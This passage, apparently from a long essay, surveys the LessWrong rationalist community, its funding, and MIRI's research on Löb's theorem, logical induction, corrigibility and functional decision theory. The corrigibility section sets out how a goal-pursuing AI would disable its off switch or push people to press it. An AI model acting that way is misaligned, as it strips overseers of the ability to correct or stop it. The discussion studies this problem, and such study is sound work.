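On politics, 36% chose "liberal", 28% "libertarian", 18% "social democrat" and 5% "conservative". Atheists made up 78% of respondents and committed believers 4%. About 62% leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. The median respondent had given $300 to charity in the past year, but a quarter had given $5,000 or more. The 66 people who reported an IQ averaged 137. This is a very poor measure of the community, since three quarters of respondents left the question blank and people with high scores have more reason to remember them.

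More of them had found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* than by any other route. In this long work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, Harry has read a great deal of science. Yudkowsky finished it in 2015, but 19% of those who had joined within the past year still found the site through it, slightly fewer than the 21% who came through Alexander's blog.

These readers do not all share Yudkowsky's views or follow his advice. He argues at length in the Sequences for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of being correct. He also recommends cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and 5% of respondents had signed up or were about to.

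The question in the 2024 census that came closest to an estimate of AI risk was about the probability of any catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The median answer was 30%, and a quarter of respondents said 10% or less. Some of them may have been thinking of pandemics or nuclear war. The median date for the Singularity was 2040, much sooner than in 2016, when at least three quarters of respondents expected it after 2042. Respondents were far more worried about catastrophe than most of the public, but they disagreed a great deal with one another, and some had evidently read Yudkowsky without coming to share his pessimism.

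Alexander's readers are a broader group. Of the 5,975 respondents to the survey in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), about 13% identified as rationalists, 44% said "sorta" and 44% said no. Alexander had the impression from his comment sections that readers wanted very harsh punishments for crime, and was surprised that 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter and 66% wanted a month or less even for a tenth offence. Outsiders who judge these communities by their comment threads could easily make the same mistake.

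The General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults, allows a rough comparison. Its 2024 respondents were 50 years old on average. Alexander's readers are younger, much more often male and more often students, but about as likely to be married. The two surveys had different questions about AI, which is the only reason his readers seem less worried about it than Americans in general. The General Social Survey's question was about whether people worried that AI would take over many jobs, while Alexander's was about existential risk. Someone can expect AI to take many jobs and still think it very unlikely to kill everyone.

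### Does the training work?

CFAR has tried since 2012 to teach what the Sequences mostly describe. Participants in its multi-day workshops practise techniques on problems from their own lives. In goal factoring, for instance, they list everything they hope to get from an activity and then look for a better way to get each thing. In units of exchange, they convert time, money and effort into one another to compare options.

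Only 7% of respondents in 2024 had attended a full CFAR workshop. Among the 19 people who had been to at least one class and answered a question about goal factoring, 37% were very comfortable with it, compared with 11% of those who had never been to a class. This is some evidence that CFAR taught people the technique, but respondents were rating themselves, and people who already liked such methods were more likely to sign up. Being comfortable with goal factoring also doesn't show that it improved anyone's life. Many respondents thought that CFAR had closed.

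Screwtape also tried some more objective tests, including one that used the Brier score, a measure of how accurate predictions are. If you give an event a probability p, your score is (p − 1)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The 2023 census had asked about events such as the release of GPT-5 by the end of 2024, and 80 people had answered all the questions Screwtape used. Their average score was 0.213. Those who had read nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212, regular meetup-goers 0.214, and people with more than five years in the community 0.202. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst had read nearly all of them. With so few people and only about half a dozen questions, even the lower average of the long-time members could easily be due to chance.

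A second test resembled the Linda problem. Half the respondents in 2024 gave separate probabilities for two predictions, one about Donald Trump's tariffs and one about cuts by DOGE, his administration's cost-cutting office. They averaged 36% for the tariffs and 23% for the cuts. The other half gave the probability that both would come true, which averaged 26%, although it should have been no higher than 23%. The excess is small enough to be due to chance. But even 23% would make sense only if the cuts would almost certainly not happen without the tariffs.

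The third test was whether people's values were consistent. The median price people would pay for five extra IQ points was $20,000, or $4,000 a point. The median respondent would give up 0.65 of a point for a year's use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which makes a month of chatbots worth about $217. Respondents valued a month of LessWrong at 0.9 of a month of chatbots, or about $195. But when they were asked directly what a monthly subscription to LessWrong would be worth, the median answer was $5. Some of the gap may not reflect inconsistency, because not everyone answered all four questions and it is reasonable to value a large gain in intelligence differently from a small loss. Screwtape, the survey's organizer, regards consistent values as "one of the load bearing pieces of rationality" and tried again with more uniform wording in the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025).

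LessWrong's founder hoped to produce people who reason unusually well about hard questions. After fifteen years, these surveys contain no good evidence that he succeeded, but they don't show that the training fails either. A proper test would randomly assign people to learn the techniques or not, which a voluntary survey can't do.

### Dispersal and return

From about 2013 many of LessWrong's best writers moved to their own blogs. Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences and posted less, and nobody replaced him as the site's main author. Alexander, a psychiatrist, started Slate Star Codex in 2013. He wrote about medicine, politics and social science for readers who did not need to know LessWrong's vocabulary, and his audience soon outgrew the forum's. Rationalists called the scattered blogs, chat groups and social media accounts "the diaspora".

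A small team inside CFAR, led by Oliver Habryka, then rebuilt the forum. According to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, the team made the version of LessWrong launched in 2017 and the AI Alignment Forum, a more specialized research site. When the team left CFAR to form its own charity, Lightcone Infrastructure, it listed the revival of LessWrong first among its achievements.

In 2017 much of what people knew about alignment was in the heads of a few researchers around MIRI and Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and newcomers had to talk to them to learn it. The community addressed this problem with its own website, the AI Alignment Forum, rather than with the textbooks and courses a university department would have used. Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that learning the basics from public material took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to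 30 hours by 2020. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Because newcomers could learn from the forum, they could enter the field without meeting the academics who might have disagreed with it.

LessWrong had its busiest year yet in 2025, with almost twice as many users as the year before. Chatbots recommend the site to hundreds or thousands of people a day. New submissions more than tripled, and many broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. Moderators spend their time rejecting posts that people wrote with help from chatbots.

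Lightcone also has a campus in downtown Berkeley called Lighthaven, with about 30,000 square feet of space for conferences, writing residencies and visiting researchers. Its staff design websites for others, including the one for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years. The scenario drew more than 9 million views, and the US vice president read it. Lightcone claims about 30% of the credit for its effect and gives the rest to the authors, but thinks their timelines were too short. Alexander, who worked on the scenario, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* that Lightcone does "the hard work" behind many of the resources they enjoy.

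Lightcone's largest claim is that LessWrong's ideas have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which it lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. It also quotes Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's AI summit and found that people in China wanted to discuss much the same list of risks as a LessWrong post. Clifford said he did not know how much of this LessWrong had caused. Lightcone made these claims while asking for money, but the one about AI companies is plausible, since DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was arguing with Yudkowsky in blog comments as early as 2008. If it is true, the community's work has been important in the sense that people who build AI took ideas from it. Those ideas could still be wrong, but their influence gives philosophers who think so more reason to answer them.

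Lightcone also points to subjects that LessWrong took seriously before most people did, such as deep learning, cryptocurrency and the COVID pandemic. This counts in the site's favour, but it is a weak test of its judgement because the list leaves out any subjects that LessWrong's users took seriously but that came to nothing.

### Shared houses and shared employers

In Berkeley and a few other cities, rationalists rent large houses together, and many of them live, work and socialize with the same people. Most of LessWrong's readers don't live like this. In 2023, 83% of survey respondents had never visited the community in California, and 6% had been part of it for some years. In 2024, 19% lived with roommates and 40% with a partner or spouse. A fifth preferred polyamory (relationships with several people who all know and agree), but about 6% had more than one partner at the time.

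A minority of members have close ties to the community. About 16% of respondents in 2024 regularly went to LessWrong meetups, and 22% had been to a Secular Solstice, a winter gathering with songs and speeches that rationalists hold in place of a religious service. Thirteen percent had found a job or an employee through the community, and 9% had been in a relationship with someone they met there. For these people, open disagreement could put a friendship or a job at risk. The same may be true in a university department, though tenured professors can disagree with colleagues without losing their jobs.

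In Screwtape's 2022 survey, 10% of respondents said LessWrong was a cult, 27% said maybe and 63% said no. The question appeared among jokes about hooded strangers and secret societies, so the answers may not be entirely serious. In 2023, 84% of respondents thought LessWrong had been good for the world.

The community also overlaps heavily with effective altruism. In 2024, 26% of respondents called themselves members of that movement and another 31% said "sorta". Effective altruists funded the community and joined it, and people from both groups have gone to work at AI companies. Some go there to do safety research, while others in the community think nobody should help these companies at all. People have complained about Lighthaven hosting an event where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke.

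### Who pays

The Atkinses paid for the Singularity Institute's first years. After them, its most important backers were rich people from the technology industry. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists everyone who has given at least $500,000, including the Thiel Foundation, created by the investor Peter Thiel, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype. Smaller donors mattered too. Nate Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, reported that 263 people gave $631,957 that summer, in its largest fundraiser to date.

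Effective altruism then brought in much larger sums. Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became a major funder of MIRI even though it had reservations about MIRI's research. By July 2022 it had given MIRI over $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money, had given nearly $900,000.

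Cryptocurrency was the other main source of money. MIRI's list of donors includes Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, and two anonymous Ethereum investors. Gifts in the boom of 2020 and 2021 were so generous that MIRI held no fundraiser for six years. But in November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist who had promised large sums for work on existential risk, and he later went to prison for fraud. The promised grants disappeared, and the bankruptcy lawyers demanded money back from groups that had already received some, including Lightcone.

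Lightcone has struggled for money since. It says that many of its institutional funders have stopped giving or give much less because of political or institutional constraints, not doubts about its value. In 2025 Lighthaven cost $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million. LessWrong and the other projects needed $1.7 million in donations, and Lightcone owed another $1 million in interest from the year before. It asked for $2 million to get through 2026 and expected to shut down and sell the campus if it raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155, just above that minimum, though donors could also give in other ways.

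MIRI is much more secure. It had just over two years of reserves at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024). A year later it expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and to need about $8 million in 2026 (MIRI, 2025). It set out to raise $6 million that December. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz, which roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

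A few wealthy people can therefore decide whether these organizations grow or close. Some of them have interests on both sides of the argument about AI, since Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic. Their support let MIRI work for years on problems that no university would have paid for, without having to convince journal referees first. But a gift of $10 million shows only that one donor found MIRI's case persuasive. Donors may not know the literature on decision theory or logic, though Open Philanthropy consulted people who did.

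## MIRI's mathematical research and the outside reviews of it, 2012 to 2018

People repeatedly asked the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. In 2012, GiveWell's co-director, Holden Karnofsky, explained in the LessWrong post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He predicted that the institute's work would most likely not affect the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that any effect it did have would be to increase the risk.

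He objected first to the plan of building an AI with a safe goal. If someone switched on such an AI designed by the institute, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, even after a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. The proof might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might leave something out, as still happens in cryptography after decades of practice. By the institute's own reasoning, even a small mistake could be fatal, and nobody would have been able to experiment first.

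Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called tool AI. A tool works out which action would score highest on some measure and explains the result to a person, whereas an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software can run as a tool, so programmers could build even a very intelligent system that doesn't act on its results, then use it to study how to build a safe agent. He also doubted that AI would arrive in one sudden jump. He was more than 90% confident that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

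Karnofsky was just as critical of the organization. It had few impressive endorsements, and its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, when its annual budget was $541,080. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little in them. But he thought their fans credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality without asking how much of the content was new, useful or important. He wanted the institute to test itself by achieving something that outsiders could recognize.

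Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or mistaken but never clearly answered by the institute in writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. He and Yudkowsky then published replies arguing that tool AI would have its own dangers, and that someone would have to study it and the alternatives before anyone could rely on it.

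Karnofsky was right that software can give advice without acting on it, and chatbots have since shown how useful this can be. But companies have turned the same models into agents, because customers want the work done for them. He anticipated this objection and answered that a programmer reckless enough to release an unsafe agent would not stop to apply a theory of friendliness. That may be true, but a careful programmer under commercial pressure might well use such a theory if it existed.

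### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

The institute was already changing when Karnofsky wrote. CFAR took over its rationality training, and the institute sold its annual conference. In 2013, under its new name, it began full-time technical research. In a conversation with Karnofsky that October, which Open Philanthropy (2013) published, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible. Muehlhauser added that Paul Christiano was developing a result on probability and mathematical logic from a workshop the year before. Mathematics partly met Karnofsky's demand for tests, since outsiders can check a theorem even if they doubt its purpose.

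MIRI's programme, which it called agent foundations, aimed to find out how an ideal reasoner that is itself part of the world should form beliefs and make choices. Soares (2016) described the method in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. The researchers imagined trying to design a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for steps that nobody would know how to take even then. They used logic because mathematicians already had exact ways of stating what a program will do, not because they expected real AI systems to work by proving theorems. One branch of the programme, on how to choose when other agents can predict your choice, led to functional decision theory.

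### Trusting a successor

Suppose a program runs a computer and must never overwrite a certain file. It may rewrite its own code, but only after proving that the new version won't overwrite the file either. Like the old version, the new one will take an action only if it can prove the action harmless. The old version can't predict which actions the new one will consider, so it must prove that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the program has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

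Let □φ mean "these axioms prove φ". For every claim φ that some action is harmless, the program needs to prove

□φ → φ

or "if these axioms prove φ, then φ is true". To see the difficulty, let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. The formula then amounts to saying that the axioms never prove 0 = 1, which means that they are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem extends the result to every statement: if the axioms prove □φ → φ, they also prove φ. The program can therefore trust a future proof that an action is harmless only if it can already prove that the action is harmless. It would have to check all its successor's actions in advance, which removes most of the point of building a cleverer successor.

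One way around this is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms. The first program can then prove that the second one's axioms are reliable, the second can do the same for the third, and so on until the axioms can't be weakened any further. Benya Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar wrote software that does this in HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs. Their program starts from an assumption about n very large infinite sets and can approve a chain of successors whose length depends on n. According to one referee in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), this was the first general-purpose system to allow chains of any length. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet built a program that updated itself in this way.

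Another reviewer pointed out that a finite chain may be enough, since a designer could choose a very large n. Soares replied that MIRI was not planning to run such programs. He thought the obstacle came from a gap in people's understanding of reasoning, and that a large n would avoid the obstacle without closing the gap.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this by inspecting the code, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both cooperate, and they do. Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, extended this result to programs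 with limited time to search for proofs.

### An AI that accepts an off switch

A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. This is harder to arrange than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI assigns a utility of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to being off, and that there is a 50% chance someone will press its off button. Leaving the button alone gives an expected utility of 5 and disabling it gives 10, so the AI will disable it. Raising the utility of being off to 12 doesn't help, because the AI will then try to get someone to press the button.

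Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the button is pressed. If someone presses it, the AI receives exactly the utility it would otherwise have expected, which is 10 here, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. But it also has no reason to keep the button working or to put one in any successor it builds. If it could finish the task slightly better by using the button's wiring for something else, it would do so.

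In an email that Soares reprinted, Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of progress, because anyone who had understood it would know that an off switch was an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and Armstrong published a workshop paper on corrigibility in 2015, but it did not solve the problem either. This problem has the clearest connection to safety of those MIRI studied, because it could arise in any machine that pursues goals, whether or not the machine uses logic.

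### Betting on mathematics

Probability theory does not account for uncertainty about mathematics. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then φ follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit may sensibly give φ a probability of 10%, but these laws rule that out.

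The usual defence of the laws of probability has the same fault. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose credences break the laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from someone who hasn't, so nobody could be safe from every Dutch book without knowing all of mathematics. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had asked for a weaker requirement that a limited reasoner could meet. MIRI's researchers found one in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which requires only that no efficient bookmaker can win without limit.

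"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share, and a price of 50 cents means a credence of 50%. A theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true. Traders are programs that respond to the day's prices with orders to buy or sell, and the reasoner has to accept every order.

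A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. Until the theorem prover settles a statement, a share in that statement is counted at every value the proofs so far allow, so a trader can't hide losses in shares that have not yet paid out. A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. Polynomial time means that the number of steps the trader needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

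An endless series of digits of pi can illustrate how this leads to sensible beliefs, if each is so far along that the theorem prover needs much longer than a day to reach it. Suppose a share in "this digit is a 7" costs 15 cents. A trader that sells one share for each of a thousand digits collects $150. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, it pays out $100 and keeps $50, and it can repeat this with the next thousand. If the price is 5 cents, a trader that buys makes $50 per thousand instead. To limit their possible losses, the traders must wait for old bets to pay out before making many new ones, but they have unlimited time. So the price has to approach 10 cents, as do the prices for the other nine possible digits. If a fast program could predict the digits better, a trader could use it and the prices would have to reflect its predictions. Once the theorem prover reaches a digit, the price of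 a share in it moves to $1 or zero.

The existence proof constructs an algorithm that, each day, combines a growing number of traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain. Such prices exist because traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change. For example, a trader that would buy a share at a low price and sell it at a high one must do neither at some price in between.

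Every logical inductor also has several other properties, and the proofs follow the same pattern as the pi example. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, sketch some of them:

- **Prices settle down.** If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 each time.
- **Beliefs run ahead of proof.** Suppose a fast program lists true statements whose proofs get longer and longer. A trader could keep buying them below $1 and waiting for the proofs, so the market must learn to price each new one near $1 well before its proof arrives. The researchers compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose conjectures kept turning out to be true.
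- **Paradoxes do no harm.** Consider a share in the statement "today's price for this share is below 50 cents". A price clearly below 50 cents makes the statement true and the share worth $1, while a price of 50 cents or more makes it worthless. Over a series of such statements, the price approaches 50 cents.
- **The reasoner trusts its future self.** If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 70%, it now gives it at least about 70%. This holds only if it learns the later probability approximately, since exact knowledge would bring the paradoxes back.

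The last property is relevant to the successor problem. Löb's theorem still prevents a system from proving that its own future proofs are reliable, but a logical inductor can have well-founded confidence in its later judgement without such a proof. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had expected probabilistic reasoning to avoid this obstacle.

This is a considerable mathematical achievement. Garrabrant and colleagues collected requirements that philosophers and mathematicians had proposed since 1950 or earlier. They designed their algorithm to meet only two: that a computer can run it and that efficient traders can't exploit it. They then proved that ten others follow from these. They also knew the literature on the problem and, as a referee would want, credited the ideas they built on.

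"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm has to simulate a growing number of traders, most of them useless, and it can't decide which questions are worth thinking about. Most importantly, its guarantees concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. You could replace the prices on the first billion days with nonsense and the market would still be a logical inductor, so the theorem can't tell you whether a particular AI system is reasoning well at a given time.

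### What the reviewers thought

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which was considering a large grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge because it did not fit any academic field, so the organization arranged a review of five recent results that MIRI had chosen. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student, and four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. One of the five results was logical induction, but MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

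Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of three of the papers: Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on successors and two forerunners of logical induction. *Inductive Coherence* is about assigning consistent probabilities to related mathematical statements, and *Asymptotic Convergence* is about learning from results that arrive after increasingly long delays. Open Philanthropy had asked the outside experts whether each paper was new, correct and difficult, and whether it shed light on how limited reasoners can reason well. It asked its own advisers whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI, and how promising it was compared with other safety research.

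| Paper | Outside experts on its quality | Advisers on its value for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | Exceptionally well written; perhaps 20 people in the world could have started such a project | One rated it about as promising as other safety research, the other less promising |
| *Inductive Coherence* | The theorems seem correct, but neither expert was much impressed | Somewhere between no special relevance and less promising than usual |
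| *Asymptotic Convergence* | One found gaps in the main proof; the other thought a competent graduate student could get the results in a day or two | No special relevance, or less promising than usual |

The reviews of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper show most clearly that the quality of the work and its value for safety are separate questions. Even the adviser who rated the paper less promising thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. But that adviser expected that real AI systems would reason by rules of thumb, use logic only occasionally, and so never face the problem the paper addressed.

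The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* made a more general objection, that the paper addresses ability rather than safety. *Inductive Coherence* describes a reasoner that eventually notices every pattern of a certain kind. The adviser argued that a system that misses some patterns can be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is, and that one that would eventually get everything right can be dangerous if it has to act before then. The adviser suggested research on Q-learning, a standard way of training AI systems by reward, as a better model. Researchers had found that Q-learning makes systems systematically overoptimistic and had corrected the problem.

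Open Philanthropy concluded that reviewers had found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Deep learning produced the powerful systems of the following decade, so the advisers' judgment now counts heavily against the programme.

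Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far. The grant partly rewarded MIRI for explaining the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when few others gave it much attention. Open Philanthropy also wanted to support unusual approaches and was unsure of its own assessment. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. But Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

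### Soares's reply and the second grant

Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was compelling by itself. MIRI was interested because the obvious methods in the two papers did not work together, and attempts to combine their advantages had led to logical induction. When an expert complained that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* was far too slow, Soares replied that earlier ideal methods could not run on any computer, so a very slow one was progress. He also thought that other researchers would fix problems like the one in Q-learning anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on questions that did not fit any established field.

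He traced most of the disagreement to two of his beliefs: that it would be very hard to make an AI smarter than humans safe without understanding the principles by which it reasons, and that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. The review did not test either belief, and a computer science professor has no special authority on them. The first is still unresolved, but the evidence so far is against the second, since no basic research by MIRI turned the field away from deep learning.

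Soares had also predicted how the reviews would turn out. He gave *Asymptotic Convergence* an 8% chance of a good outside review and *Inductive Coherence* 20%, and neither got one. But he gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper 10%, and its one outside review was excellent. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer found gaps in a proof, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI published clarifications to fill them.

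MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, a lukewarm review is weak evidence that the work is poor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers are unimpressed by 80% of valuable work in this area and by 95% of worthless work. By Bayes' theorem, a lukewarm review then multiplies the odds that the work is valuable by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, which hardly changes them. An enthusiastic review multiplies the odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 4, enough to offset about eight lukewarm ones if the reviewers judged independently. MIRI's position is therefore reasonable, but it is convenient for MIRI because it leaves critics little chance of showing that the work is poor.

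The next year, Open Philanthropy (2017) reported a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, whom it called outstanding but did not name. Largely because of this review, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, and claimed only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. The review changed its view of the quality of the work much more than its view of whether the work would reduce AI risk. Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years and saw the arguments for and against in much the same way.

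As of 2026, mostly other theorists have used these results. Soares reported in 2016 that the progress on logical uncertainty had already suggested new ideas in decision theory. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the approach to agents that have to choose actions as well as form beliefs. Kumar's attempt to extend the work on successors was slow because HOL itself needed more development first. AI companies do not build their models around logical inductors, and MIRI later gave up the research plans that produced the inductors. Corrigibility has spread furthest outside MIRI, but as the name of a problem. People who train AI models now use the word for a model's willingness to accept correction, though they do not have the general solution that MIRI was looking for.

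## Functional decision theory and the philosophers' objections, 2017 to 2026

MIRI's researchers came to decision theory by asking how a program should choose when other agents can predict what it will do. Philosophers had argued about a similar question since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. MIRI's answer is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed as a replacement for the two theories that most philosophers in the field defend.

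### Newcomb's problem

You face two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. You may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected you to take both.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only box B would be very good news, because it would make it 99% likely that the box is full. The expected values are

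one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nothing you do now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that it is full, the expected values are

one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

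Taking both boxes is therefore $1,000 better whatever the prediction was. Causal theorists know that people who take one box usually leave richer. They say that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person can't change that once the boxes are in place.

The puzzle arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these prizes, EDT favours taking only one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

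EDT has trouble with other cases. In XOR Blackmail, devised by Soares and Fallenstein, you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. She explains all this in the letter. A follower of EDT who receives it pays, because paying would be evidence of having no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether you have termites. Suppose 1% of houses have them, an invented figure. People who would pay then lose $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for people who would refuse.

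Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that EDT takes too many correlations into account and CDT too few. They wanted a theory that recommends taking one box but ignoring the letter.

### How functional decision theory works

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6288 and 1048 will both display 7336, although neither affects the other. If you imagine the sum coming out differently, you have to imagine both displays changing. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection. Yudkowsky and Soares call the connection between the displays "subjunctive dependence", because both displays depend on the mathematical function that the calculators compute. They think a good predictor is connected to you in this way because she has a model of how you decide, whereas termites are not.

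On FDT, you should treat your choice as the output of a mathematical function, and choose the output that would have the best results given everything that depends on it. Let V be the value of the outcome, E its expected value, and a the option you are considering. Each theory ranks options by a different quantity:

EDT: E(V | act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(F(x) = a))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting one variable in your model of the world directly and changing only what depends on it. A CDT agent sets her physical act, so the prediction, which came earlier, stays the same. An FDT agent sets F(x), the output of her decision function F when it receives the information x. Her act and the prediction both depend on F(x), so she calculates an expected $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, and takes one. In XOR Blackmail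 the termites don't depend on F(x), so she refuses to pay.

FDT differs most from its rivals when you can see the result of the prediction. In a version of Newcomb's problem by the computer scientist Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects you to take that box alone when you see it full. Suppose you see the million. Followers of both CDT and EDT take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent considers what would follow if her decision function, given the sight of a full box B, returned "one box" or "both". If it returns "one box", there is a 99% chance that she sees a full box and gets the million, and a 1% chance that the predictor errs, in which case she finds box B empty and takes the $1,000. Her expected payoff is then $990,010, compared with $11,000 if the function returns "both". So she takes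 only box B, even though she can see the $1,000 in the other box.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this odd-looking choice by pointing out that many people accept the same reasoning elsewhere. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she expects you to pay her $1,000 when you arrive. Once you are safe, paying gains you nothing. The driver can tell that followers of CDT and EDT wouldn't pay, so she leaves them to die. People who would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes give different answers to two problems with the same structure.

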